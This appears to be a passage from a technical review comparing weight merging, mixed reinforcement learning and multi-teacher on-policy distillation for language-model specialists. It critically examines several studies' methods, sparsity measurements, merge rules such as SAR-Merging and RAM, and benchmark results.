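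A short limit on answer length is a plausible cause. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that this base model and DeepScaleR both lose accuracy when the limit cuts off their reasoning, and that omitting a model's usual prompt format also lowers scores. In their tests, DeepScaleR's RL training raised the score from 84.9% to 87.8%, while Wu and colleagues measured a rise from 33.9% to 52.8%. Most of that larger gain may come from finishing answers within the limit or formatting them as expected. If so, a merged model that wrote longer answers could lose many points without reasoning any worse.

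Other results in the 1.5-billion-weight experiments may also be unreliable. The plain average of DeepScaleR and RLinf has the same scores as the plain average of DeepScaleR and E1, 55.64% on GSM8K and 47.34% on MATH. A tie on both benchmarks to two decimal places suggests a copying error or that one model was tested twice. The coding specialist, DeepCoder, scored 57.3% on competition mathematics but only 4.8% on school mathematics, almost certainly because of a problem extracting its answers.

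The evaluation at 7 billion weights looks sounder. Wu and colleagues measured 80.1% for Oat-Zero, close to the 79.4% that Hochlehnert and colleagues found on the smaller set. Wu and colleagues' score for the base model, 71.5%, is higher than the 64.3% in the independent tests, but most of the RL merges would fall below even 64.3%.

### Update sparsity and its measurement

Wu and colleagues blame the failures on update sparsity, the share of weights that training leaves unchanged:

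sparsity = 1 − (number of changed weights / total number of weights)

Wu and colleagues count a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.00001. In their sample, the share of unchanged weights ranged from 47% to 86% for RL models and from 2% to 60% for SFT models. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used the same threshold and found that RL left at least 68.5% of the weights unchanged in every model examined.

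These figures depend heavily on how the weights are stored. Most of these models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. With a learning rate of 0.000001, a typical Adam update moves a weight by about 0.000001, so a stored weight needs around 60 updates in the same direction before it rounds to the next value. Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy in which these small changes add up, but the released model contains only the rounded values.

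*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that rounding removes updates smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. It also reports that GRPO became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005. RL therefore tends to use learning rates at which many changes are too small to store.

A fixed threshold makes the measurement less accurate because it misses small changes. Near 0.0005, neighbouring bfloat16 values are only about 0.000004 apart, so a weight can move by two steps and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, instead count a weight as unchanged only if the two stored values differ by no more than 0.1%, which in bfloat16 means they are identical. By that measure, DeepScaleR's sparsity is 53.8% rather than 77.4%, and DeepCoder's is 45.5% rather than 70.3%. RL still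 changed fewer weights than SFT, but the difference is smaller.

The sparsity of RL updates also depends on the learning rate. Most of it disappeared when Zhu, Zhang and colleagues raised the rate. They conclude that RL makes very small changes to some weights and that rounding hides them. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model already produces.

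Sparsity doesn't explain why one set of RL models merged well and the other badly. At the same threshold, RL left 75% to 79% of the weights unchanged in Ren and colleagues' models, and 70% to 77% in Wu and colleagues' models with 1.5 billion weights. If sparse updates were enough to ruin a merge, Ren and colleagues' specialists should have merged badly too.

#### Orthogonal changes

Wu and colleagues also found that the changes in pairs of RL models were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer. They infer that each run learns its own shortcut to better answers and that these shortcuts don't combine. Ren and colleagues also describe RL updates as orthogonal, but give this as the reason they merge well. Cosine similarity can't show which interpretation is right, for the reasons that apply to task vectors in general.

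However, RL runs seem to change many of the same weights, though in largely unrelated directions. MATH-RL changed 14% of the weights and Oat-Zero 23%. In total, 11.5% of all weights changed in both runs, compared with the 3% or so expected if each had changed weights at random. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues likewise found more overlap than chance among five RL models from one base checkpoint. MATH-RL and Oat-Zero moved about half of their shared weights in opposite directions, as expected by chance.

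Opposing weight changes explain only part of the loss from merging. Only 0.56% of the weights changed in opposite directions in DeepScaleR and E1, yet standard merges of the two lost 5 to 11 points on MATH.

Wu and colleagues also compared the activations of the merged models and their specialists on GSM8K prompts. The merged SFT model's activations lay on a smooth ridge between those of its two specialists, while the merged RL model's lay outside the region where activations were most concentrated. This fits their account, but the comparison covers only one layer of one SFT pair and one RL pair, with the activations reduced to two dimensions.

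### SAR-Merging

Wu and colleagues designed sensitivity-aware resolving merging, or SAR-Merging, to keep the changes that matter most to each RL specialist. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the base checkpoint from both specialists and sort the weights into those that neither changed, those that only one changed, those that both moved in the same direction, and those that they moved in opposite directions.
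2. Where the directions are opposite, estimate each specialist's Fisher information from a small set of validation examples. Keep the change from the specialist whose outputs are more sensitive to that weight, and discard the other.
3. Everywhere else, add the two changes.
4. Among the weights that only one specialist changed, take the half with the smallest changes. Set a random 20% of these to zero and multiply the rest by 1.25, as DARE would.
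5. Multiply the result by a scale λ and add it to the base checkpoint.

For the task vectors A = (0.8, 0, −0.3, 0.1) and B = (0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1) from the earlier example, SAR-Merging gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 for the first, second and fourth weights before the random dropping and scaling. For the third, it keeps −0.3 if specialist A is more sensitive to that weight and 0.5 otherwise, whereas TIES would always keep 0.5 because it is larger.

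SAR-Merging clearly beat the standard rules on MATH in every RL pair. It also beat RAM, a rule designed for RL-trained agents, whose updates Wu and colleagues describe as denser. Removing the step that chooses between opposing changes hurt SAR-Merging most, lowering the score of the merged MATH-RL and Oat-Zero model from 70.8% to 63.5%. Removing either the random dropping or the rescaling lowered it by two or three points.

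Even so, at 7 billion weights, merging gave a lower MATH score than either specialist or even the base checkpoint. SAR-Merging also had an advantage over the standard rules because it used validation examples. Wu and colleagues suggest taking these from part of GSM8K, one of the benchmarks in the comparison. They don't describe a search for the best scale for task arithmetic or TIES, although a badly chosen scale can lower either rule's score by many points.

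The merge of DeepScaleR and DeepCoder was meant to combine mathematics with coding. On HumanEval, models merged with the standard rules scored 10% to 16% and the SAR-Merging model scored 30.9%, against 36.6% for DeepCoder alone. But DeepScaleR, the mathematics specialist, scored 32.9% on its own, and DeepCoder outscored it on MATH. The two specialists therefore hardly differed in the skills the merge was meant to combine.

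### Can both results be right?

Ren and colleagues merged specialists for different tasks trained with one recipe, whereas Wu and colleagues mostly merged models for the same task from independent groups. Either difference might explain the opposite results, but the difference in tasks is less likely to, because model soups show that specialists for the same task are usually the easiest to merge, and the mathematics and coding pair failed despite its nominally different tasks.

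The difference in recipes is more promising. Ren and colleagues' RL specialists shared an SFT stage, a learning rate and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Independent groups may have used different prompts, answer lengths and amounts of training, so a merged model might fit no single prompt format well. Neither study tested this. Ren and colleagues could have done so with fairly little extra work, because they had already trained specialists for the same tasks with three RL algorithms. Merging two mathematics specialists trained with different algorithms would have varied the recipe while keeping the task and starting checkpoint fixed.

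Wu and colleagues' results also lack a simple control, which is to move the base checkpoint halfway along a single task vector. A plain average of two specialists moves it halfway along both. If moving along one alone also lowers the score, something other than interference between specialists is responsible. Half of an RL change may not work on its own, or the test may not suit the resulting model. The merges at 7 billion weights fell so far below the base checkpoint that this control would be worth running first.

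Training specialists specifically for the comparison is the better way to test whether RL makes merging easier, because researchers can keep everything else the same. Ren and colleagues kept the tasks and architecture the same, but not the starting checkpoint or the learning rate. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that RL specialists trained from a shared SFT checkpoint with a common recipe can be merged in pairs with little loss in total score. A single company would train and merge specialists in much the same way, so the result is useful even though the cause is uncertain.

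Tests on released models show what someone would get by downloading them and applying a standard merging rule. Wu and colleagues' results give good reason to expect problems when merging 7-billion-weight RL models trained for mathematics, and to compare any merge with the base checkpoint before using it. The tests can't show that RL causes these problems, because the SFT and RL models also differ in developer, data and length of training, and one of the SFT models had RL as well. Wu and colleagues note that matching SFT and RL models from the same base checkpoint are hard to find.

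Both studies score single replies to single prompts, so neither tests merging on agentic tasks.

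## Merging against mixed reinforcement learning over several domains

Neither of those RL studies trained a model on all the tasks together, so they can't show whether mixed training would work better. *To Mix or To Merge* and *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) make that comparison. Each trained five RL specialists, in mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use, and one mixed model on the same domains. Both also tested on-policy distillation as a replacement for the merge. Developers have made different choices between these two methods. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) used distillation instead of weight merging, while *K2-Horizon* (2026) used weight merging.

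### How multi-teacher on-policy distillation works

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the method in these steps:

1. Fine-tune one model with SFT on all the domains. This is the base checkpoint.
2. Train one specialist per domain from it with RL, then freeze the specialists. They are now the teachers.
3. Start a student from the same base checkpoint, give it a prompt, and let it write a complete attempt.
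4. Run the teacher for that prompt's domain over the attempt, to get the teacher's probabilities for the next token at every position.
5. Update the student to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's, then repeat with new prompts.

At each position, the update reduces

Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)), summed over all possible next tokens v

where p is the student's distribution and q the teacher's. This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree. Suppose the student gives two tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.51. In the simplest version of the method, the update uses only the token that the student actually wrote. If it wrote the first, the update raises that token's probability with a weight of log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. If it wrote the second, the update lowers that token's probability with a weight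 of log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61.

Ordinary RL gives one reward for a whole attempt, while distillation gives a signal for every token, so the student needs fewer attempts. In experiments by Ma, Wei and colleagues, distillation reached its final level on instruction following after about 25,000 attempts in that domain, while mixed RL needed at least 150,000 to get close. But distillation uses no reward, so the student learns to imitate the teachers even when they are wrong.

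A simpler option, off-policy distillation, fine-tunes the student on the teachers' attempts. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of distillation and found almost no difference in accuracy, despite the usual objection that an off-policy student never practises continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation took 14.8 to 23.1 times as many training GPU hours as SFT on the teachers' successful attempts.

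The teachers should come from the student's own base checkpoint. When Ma, Wei and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger model, the student's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 51.5% to 45.6%, about the same as before training. A version that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position scored only 0.9%. The larger model's probabilities were too far from the student's, with an initial divergence of 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the specialist.

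#### Distillation as an approximate merge

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, show that distillation and Fisher-weighted averaging aim at nearly the same weights. The divergence between student and teacher is zero when their weights are equal, and it can't go lower, so its gradient there is zero too. The first term that remains is the curvature, which is the teacher's Fisher information matrix F_d. For a student with weights θ near teacher d with weights θ_d,

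KL(student ‖ teacher d) ≈ ½ (θ − θ_d)ᵀ F_d (θ − θ_d)

Adding this up over the teachers, each with a weight p_d for its domain, and minimising gives

θ = (Σ p_d F_d)⁻¹ Σ p_d F_d θ_d

Keeping only the diagonal of each matrix gives the formula of Matena and Raffel. The approximation's error grows with the cube of the distance between the student and the teachers, so it is useful only for specialists that have stayed close together.

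Liu and colleagues use unlabelled prompts to solve for one coefficient per specialist instead of computing the full matrices. On a 3-billion-parameter model with three RL specialists, the merged model averaged 32.5, against 30.9 for a student distilled for 600 steps.

### One SFT checkpoint and five domains

*To Mix or To Merge* starts from Qwen3-4B-Base and applies one round of SFT on 14 million examples to produce the shared checkpoint. Each specialist then trained for 400 steps of RLVR, and the mixed model trained for 1,000 steps on the five datasets combined. Each of these steps used 128 prompts with 16 attempts per prompt. Distillation took another 300 smaller steps.

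The paper tests the models on nine benchmarks. The table shows six of them, but the average and retained gain cover all nine. LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA tests graduate-level science, IFBench tests responses to requests with checkable constraints, and BFCL tests tool calls. In the specialists' column, each score comes from the specialist in that benchmark's domain.

| Score (%) | SFT checkpoint | Specialists | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES | Mixed RL | Distillation |
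|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 51.3 | 70.4 | 64.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.9 | 65.0 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 60.8 | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 52.0 | 58.9 | 57.7 | 52.6 | 57.7 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| GPQA | 42.7 | 53.8 | 50.1 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| IFBench | 38.4 | 59.5 | 40.8 | 61.6 | 54.8 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| BFCL | 50.1 | 59.1 | 53.2 | 59.3 | 61.7 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
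| Average of nine | 48.0 | 60.2 | 53.7 | 60.2 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 61.6 |
| Retained gain | 0 | 100 | 47 | 100 | 107 | 108 | 111 |

Plain averaging lost more than half the gain. TIES, mixed RL and distillation scored within 0.6 points of each other, and all three beat the specialists' average. The paper compares six weight merges and two kinds of distillation with a single mixed run, using scores on these same benchmarks, so a lead of half a point is weak evidence that one method is better.

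The "Merging" column in the paper's main results table contains the distillation scores, which a reader could easily mistake for weight-merging scores. The conclusion that mixed RL matches merging also holds for TIES, but not for plain averaging.

#### What the average hides

Task arithmetic matched the specialists on average because its results in mathematics and instruction following made up for losing most of the improvement in coding. On LiveCodeBench v6 it retained 8% of the coding specialist's gain. The scores on that benchmark are multiples of 1/175, and the paper counts one attempt per problem, so task arithmetic solved one more problem than the SFT checkpoint, while the specialist solved twelve more. Differences that small are partly luck, but task arithmetic also retained only 23% of the gain on LiveCodeBench v5, which was scored with eight attempts per problem. A developer who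 chose it by its average would get a good model that had gained little from the coding specialist.

Mixed RL also has uneven effects within a domain. The paper reports how often the mathematics specialist and the mixed model solved each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems in 64 attempts. By these figures, the mixed model did better on 12 problems, worse on 9 and the same on 9, although the paper's text gives different counts. Four problems account for most of the mixed model's lead. On one of them, the specialist's success rate was 5% and the mixed model's was 55%.

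### Which skills a merged model inherits

Two models with equal scores can solve different problems. *To Mix or To Merge* tests for this by listing the problems that each model solves but the SFT checkpoint doesn't. It pools the five specialists' lists and uses cosine similarity to measure how closely each combined model's list matches the pool. The TIES merge matched best on most domains. The mixed and distilled models had either learned to solve more problems outside the pool or missed more of the problems in it. For every method, the match was closest in mathematics.

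The paper concludes that merging mostly passes on existing skills while joint training produces new ones. This is plausible, but the measure leaves out problems that a model used to solve and now fails. With one attempt per problem, it also counts lucky successes as new skills.

#### Policy neighbourhoods

Merged models sometimes beat a specialist in its own domain, and *To Mix or To Merge* tries to predict when. A TIES merge of the mathematics and coding specialists raised the AIME 2025 score from 70.4% to 72.4%, and a merge of the coding and tool-use specialists raised the LiveCodeBench v5 score from 65.0% to 66.5%. But merging the coding specialist with the mathematics one lowered the LiveCodeBench score to 60.4%. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) did not find the same gain in mathematics. It reports that a 7-billion-weight model built by summing the mathematics and coding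 weight changes scored below the mathematics specialist on AIME 2025.

The proposed explanation is that specialist B helps on domain A if it behaves much like the merged model there. The paper calls B a policy neighbour of A if

KL(specialist B ‖ merged model) ≤ KL(specialist A ‖ merged model) + 0.02

with both divergences measured on prompts from domain A. By this rule, coding is a neighbour of mathematics on mathematics prompts, but mathematics isn't a neighbour of coding on coding prompts, which fits the results above.

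The evidence for the rule is thin. The paper chose a threshold of 0.02 because a pattern appeared at that value, and says the right threshold may be more complicated. The pattern also has exceptions. Every other domain counts as a neighbour of instruction following, and merging any of them raised the score on IFEval but slightly lowered the score on IFBench, a harder test of instruction following. Science isn't a neighbour of coding, yet adding the science specialist raised the LiveCodeBench v6 score by two problems. The calculation also requires the merged model, so a developer can't use it to decide which specialists to merge, and it is simpler to test the merged model directly.

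#### Self-verification

The largest difference between mixing and merging in *To Mix or To Merge* comes from a test of whether a model can check its own work. Each model judged its own attempts in four domains, excluding tool use. It saw only the final answer in the outcome test and judged whether that answer was correct, while in the process test it saw only the reasoning and judged whether that reasoning supported a correct answer.

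| Judging score | Outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Tool-use specialist | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| Weight merge | 80.6 | 82.3 |
| Distillation | 78.9 | 81.0 |
| Mixed RL | 73.9 | 58.1 |

The mixed model was far worse at judging reasoning than the SFT checkpoint it started from. The tool-use specialist was the best judge, even on mathematics and code. The paper suggests that working through several turns taught the specialist to check intermediate results, and that mixed training rewarded superficial patterns instead.

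Both explanations are premature because each model judges its own attempts, and most of those are correct. The mixed model followed 93.5% of the IFEval prompts, so if the score is the share of right verdicts, accepting everything would earn about 94. The weight merge's 91.0 on the outcome test for these prompts is therefore not evidence that it can spot an error. The mixed model's 27.5 on the process test indicates a real change in behaviour, since it must have rejected at least 70% of its correct attempts. But the paper also counts an unreadable verdict as a rejection, so the model may just have stopped following the required format. Giving all the models the same set of attempts, half of them wrong, would separate these possibilities.

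### A second comparison at two sizes

Wu, Yang and colleagues used two models already trained to follow instructions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-8B. They ran Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode, which is meant to answer without a long reasoning trace first. Each specialist and the distilled model trained for 300 steps, and the mixed model trained for 800. Three of the five datasets and the mixture proportions come from *To Mix or To Merge*, which makes the two studies unusually easy to compare. All scores are averages over 32 attempts per prompt.

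The table gives the average over eight benchmarks, the retained gain calculated from that average, and the retained gain on IFBench alone. The merges use fully fine-tuned specialist models.

| | 4B: average | 4B: retained (%) | 4B: IFBench retained (%) | 8B: average | 8B: retained (%) | 8B: IFBench retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 42.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialists | 63.9 | 100 | 100 | 53.8 | 100 | 100 |
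| Plain average | 58.7 | 25 | 11 | 43.9 | 16 | 4 |
| TIES | 61.7 | 69 | 64 | 49.0 | 59 | 70 |
| Task arithmetic | 63.7 | 97 | 57 | 53.7 | 99 | 66 |
| Mixed RL | 62.3 | 77 | 51 | 54.6 | 107 | 71 |
| Distillation | 63.3 | 92 | 91 | 53.2 | 95 | 100 |

Task arithmetic scored 1.4 points higher than mixed RL on the smaller model and 0.9 points lower on the larger one, which has 8 billion weights. The mixed model's lead at the larger size comes entirely from mathematics, where it scored 6.5 and 7.3 points higher than the specialist on two years of AIME. When those two benchmarks are excluded, mixed RL retained 85% of the gain, task arithmetic 87% and distillation 93%.

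The mathematics result is striking because the mixed model trained on only two thirds as many mathematics prompts as the specialist. Wu, Yang and colleagues attribute it to help from the other domains. Answer length may also have contributed. The 8-billion model scored 19.0% on AIME 2025 in non-thinking mode, while *To Mix or To Merge* reports 65.6% for the smaller Qwen3-4B in thinking mode. The 8-billion model therefore probably had much of the ability already, and a longer run may have brought more of it out.

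#### Related and unrelated domains

The mathematics specialist improved at science nearly as much as the science specialist did. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the GPQA score rose from 57.2% to 61.8% after mathematics training and to 62.2% after science training. Training on instructions, by contrast, lowered the BFCL score for tool use from 63.9% to 54.1%.

The weights have a similar structure. In a middle layer, the task vectors for mathematics and science had a cosine similarity of 0.022 on the smaller model and 0.051 on the larger one. For mathematics and code it was about 0.01, and for every pair involving instructions or tool use it was within 0.0023 of zero. Wu, Yang and colleagues argue that each reasoning specialist therefore benefits somewhat from the other two while the instruction specialist gets no benefit, which is why merging preserves reasoning so well and instruction following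 so badly. Marczak and colleagues similarly found that image tasks keep more of their gains when they share directions.

Tool use is a counterexample. Its task vector was as isolated as the one for instructions, and the instruction specialist was bad at tool use, yet task arithmetic retained 95% of the tool-use gain on the smaller model. A developer therefore can't predict much about a merge from how much one specialist harms another task.

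#### Merge rules and LoRA

Task arithmetic beat TIES by 2.0 points on the smaller model and 4.7 on the larger one, whereas TIES was slightly ahead in *To Mix or To Merge*. A likely reason is how the task vectors were scaled. Wu, Yang and colleagues add 0.6 of every task vector, three times as much as a plain average would, while their TIES merge averages the surviving changes without enlarging them. Tuning the scale might have closed much of the gap.

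Wu, Yang and colleagues searched over the scale for task arithmetic on the 8-billion model. Accuracy kept improving as the scale rose from 0.3 to 1, but the average answer grew from 2,042 to 7,334 tokens. At a scale of 1, about 66% of the answers contained a reasoning trace even though the model was in non-thinking mode, because the merge had overridden that setting. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have picked this version. They chose 0.6 to avoid the problem, but even there the answers were longer than the specialists', so some of the merge's success in mathematics may come from extra tokens.

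Specialists trained with LoRA scored within 1.4 points of the fully fine-tuned ones on every benchmark. Merging them worked slightly less well, retaining 86% of their gain on the smaller model and 94% on the larger one. That is much better than the LoRA results on image classifiers, where even the best merging rule retained well under half of the gain.

*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* reports that the 16-bit rounding that hides small RL changes can also distort a merge. The format used to store and test the merged model can therefore affect its score.

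#### More right answers, no new ones

Wu, Yang and colleagues also tested whether any of the methods let the 4-billion-parameter model solve problems it previously could not. With one attempt at each AIME problem, the specialist and the three combined models scored 4.5 to 6.9 points higher than the base checkpoint. With 32 attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, none of the combined models' scores were distinguishable from the base checkpoint's. The combined models had become more reliable at problems the base checkpoint could already solve occasionally. They also did not score below it on factual recall or reasoning over long documents, which the training did not cover.

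### GPU hours

Wu, Yang and colleagues also found that mixed RL took less compute than separate training. Their figure of 58% for the smaller model leaves out distillation, so the comparable figure in *To Mix or To Merge* is 64%, not the headline 58.3%.

| | Five specialists | Distillation | Mixed RL | Mixed RL / specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Mix or To Merge*, 4B | 15,778.5 hours, 2,000 steps | 1,451.9 | 10,050.6 hours, 1,000 steps | 64% |
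| Wu, Yang and colleagues, 4B | 5,220 hours, 1,500 steps | 741 | 3,042 hours, 800 steps | 58% |
| Wu, Yang and colleagues, 8B | 4,670 hours, 1,500 steps | 899 | 3,138 hours, 800 steps | 67% |

In all three rows, the mixed run took about half as many steps, but each step used 9% to 27% more compute than a specialist's average step. Mixing therefore doesn't save compute in itself. Which method uses less depends on how much training each needs to reach a given score.

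*To Mix or To Merge* has the only direct test. Merging specialists trained for 200 steps each, 1,000 in total, gave an average score of 57.0. The mixed run of 1,000 steps reached 61.2, a lead of 4.15 points. If GPU time per step stayed constant throughout each specialist's training, their 1,000 steps took about 7,900 GPU hours, so the mixed run still had about a quarter more compute. The extra compute probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since doubling the specialists' training only brought the merged model level with the mixed run.

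These totals exclude the search for good merge settings or mixture proportions. Neither study reports a search over proportions, although Wu, Yang and colleagues conclude that proportions matter a great deal.

### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies find that a good merge, a mixed run and distillation score about the same on average, that plain averaging does poorly, and that the reasoning domains help one another. They disagree most about instruction following. In *To Mix or To Merge*, mixed RL retained 108% of the specialist's gain on IFBench. Wu, Yang and colleagues used the same instruction data in the same proportion, but their mixed runs retained 51% and 71%. They attribute the lower retention to the small share of instruction prompts, 19% of the mixture, and the lack of help from other domains.

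The share can't be the whole explanation, because it was the same in both studies. In both, the mixed model also received about half as many instruction prompts as the specialist. But training ran for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.000002 in *To Mix or To Merge*, and for 800 steps at half that rate in Wu, Yang and colleagues' study. Their mixed runs may have been unfinished, since they report that mixed RL was still closing the gap after the other methods had ended. Running their mixture for longer would be an easy way to check. The starting checkpoint, which had seen different SFT data, could also explain the difference.

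The studies also disagree about whether a distilled student can beat its teachers. Wu, Yang and colleagues say it generally can't, since it only learns to match them. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the distilled model beat the relevant specialist on six of the nine benchmarks, including AIME 2025, by about four points. This is possible because one student learns from all five teachers, and what it learns from the coding teacher can help it with mathematics. It is unclear why that happened in one study and hardly at all in the other.

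#### Other comparisons

Two further studies compare the same methods with different models. Ma, Wei and colleagues trained specialists for mathematics, instruction following and software repair from a model with 30 billion weights. Across the three domains, plain averaging retained a mean of 33% of the specialists' gain, task arithmetic 86%, mixed RL 88% and distillation 94%. Mixed RL's results were more even across domains than those of task arithmetic, which retained all of the gain in instruction following but only 73% in mathematics.

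Xie and colleagues repeated their runs with three random seeds, which the other studies apparently didn't. On Qwen3-8B, with specialists for mathematics, instructions and an agentic task, mixed RL retained 102.3% of the gain and the best merge 98.9%. In a second setting with three agentic tasks, the figures were 100.3% and 99.0%. The 102.3% figure has a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so differences of a few per cent between single runs, such as those in both main studies, could easily come from the seed. Merging did worse with smaller models and when the specialists' skills overlapped. McClendon likewise found no detectable difference between merging and joint RL on an interactive benchmark.

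For a developer with a few RL specialists trained from one checkpoint, the choice between mixed training and merging has little effect on the average score, as long as the merge isn't a plain average of the weights. For a developer with no specialists yet, a mixed run is probably the better use of GPU hours. As with SFT, it is worth merging existing specialists before trying a mixed run, and testing each skill separately.

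### Specialists that have drifted further

Nearly all the specialists in these comparisons were trained from the shared checkpoint with RL alone, which keeps them close to that checkpoint. When specialists also go through SFT, both merging and distillation can fail.

In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) distilled five specialists, two trained with RL and three with SFT, into a student with 4 billion weights. Plain distillation retained an average of 42.8% of the specialists' gain. The student nearly matched the RL-trained finance specialist, scoring 74.3% against 75.0%. But it learned almost nothing from the SFT-trained tool-use specialist, improving from 5.3% to 7.9% when the specialist scored 66.7%.

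Merging was a good way to prepare the student for distillation. Starting from a plain average raised the retained gain to 53.8%. Kim and colleagues then paused every 25 updates and added 0.3 of the task vector for any domain that was lagging, which raised the retained gain to 86.9%. The timing mattered, since adding the same total amounts at the start gave 79.0%, and adding them to a student that had already finished distillation gave 23.3%, worse than not merging.

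Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, found the same with six specialists that had each gone through large-scale SFT and then RL. The best weight merge, TIES, retained 42.3% of the gain, and plain distillation retained 30.0%. Their recipe starts from the average of the base checkpoint and all the specialists, then trains on prompts that a specialist solves and the base checkpoint doesn't. It gives every domain equal weight and uses a frozen copy of the merged model as an extra teacher to limit drift. The recipe retained 91.3% of the gain, and 97.0% after a short second stage for the domain that lagged. Starting from the base checkpoint instead of the merge lowered retention from 91.3% to 71.4%.

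These percentages make some of the differences look larger than they are, because the specialists were only 3.6 points better than the base checkpoint on average. The gap between TIES and plain distillation is less than half a point. Liang and colleagues also used fixed settings for their merges. They did not include a mixed run, so the experiment doesn't show whether mixing would have done better.

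The results also seem to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that further joint distillation made their merged model worse. The distance between the specialists probably explains the difference. If RL specialists are close enough for the second-order approximation to hold, a well-chosen merge already achieves most of the gains distillation could provide, and more updates mainly degrade it. If they are far apart, the approximation fails, and distillation can still improve the merged model substantially.

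## Merging agents trained by reinforcement learning

Most studies that compare merging to mixed RL score one reply per prompt, so a merged model can do well in them and still fail to finish an agentic task.

Researchers were merging models that choose actions before language-model agents became common. In *Merging Decision Transformers*, Lawson and Qureshi (2023) averaged the weights of small models trained on different simulated locomotion problems. A shared pretrained starting point, larger models and Fisher weighting were all important to the result. A decision transformer learns to predict actions from recorded behaviour, so its training is closer to SFT than to RL on its own attempts.

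### Signal dilution and the RAM rule

*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, by Yuan, Shi and colleagues, merges three agents that other groups had released. One writes code, one calls tools, and one (the "memory" agent) answers questions about very long documents. All three started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Counting only changes above 0.00001, reinforcement learning had changed 3.2% of the weights in the coding agent, 46.2% in the tool-use agent and 54.3% in the memory agent.

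Yuan and colleagues argue that older merge rules fail on agents trained by reinforcement learning because averaging shrinks the change to a weight that only one agent changed. They call this signal dilution. Of the weights that the tool-use agent changed, 40.8% were unchanged in both other agents, compared with 47.5% for the memory agent.

In a test of this idea, adding only one agent's unique changes to the base checkpoint improved that agent's own skill considerably and hardly changed the other skills. Shrinking the unique changes to a third, as a three-way average would, sharply reduced performance on the agent's own tasks.

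Their rule, reinforced agent merging (RAM), therefore treats shared and unique changes differently. For each weight, the merged change is:

- zero, if no agent changed the weight
- λ_t τ_t, if only agent t changed it
- the average of the changes, taken over the agents that made one, if two or more agents changed it.

In plain RAM, λ_t is 1. A variant called RAM+ enlarges the unique changes to compensate for what averaging does to the shared ones:

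λ_t = 1 + r × min(ρ_t, α)

Here ρ_t is the number of shared weights that agent t changed divided by the number of unique weights it changed. Yuan and colleagues set r to 0.1 and α to 2, so no change grows by more than 20%.

For the earlier task vectors A = (0.8, 0, −0.3, 0.1) and B = (0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1), RAM gives (0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1). Each specialist has two shared changes and one unique change, so ρ is 2 and λ is 1.2 for both. RAM+ therefore gives (0.96, 0.72, 0.1, 0.1). Because RAM ignores signs, it averages the opposing changes on the third weight to 0.1, which is far from what either specialist learned. TIES would keep B's 0.5.

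Dilution can't fully explain the older rules' losses. Task arithmetic with a scale of 1 keeps every unique change at full size, and Yuan and colleagues included that value in their search for the best scale. More likely, no single scale suits both shared and unique changes, which RAM treats separately. The coding agent also fits the dilution explanation poorly. Only 6.3% of its changes were unique, or about 0.2% of the model's weights, so RAM averages nearly all of its changes with those of at least one other agent.

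### What the twelve tests show

Yuan and colleagues tested the merged models on four scores in each domain. The table gives the averages.

| Average score | Coding | Tool use | Memory | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 48.7 |
| Specialist in that domain | 40.7 | 73.6 | 78.9 | 64.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 | 58.3 |
| TIES | 41.5 | 62.4 | 76.2 | 60.0 |
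| DARE, then task arithmetic | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| RAM | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 64.8 |
| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 66.6 |

Tool use shows the clearest loss from a standard merging rule. On one test that requires several calls to different functions, the base checkpoint scored 55, the specialist 89 and task arithmetic 69.5, so the merge kept 43% of the specialist's gain. Applying DARE before task arithmetic raised the score to 89.5, which recovered the whole gain, and RAM+ scored 91.0.

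The coding scores are weak evidence of whether merging combines skills. The memory agent averaged 40.8 on the coding tests, slightly above the coding agent, so a merged model could do well on them without gaining anything from the coding agent.

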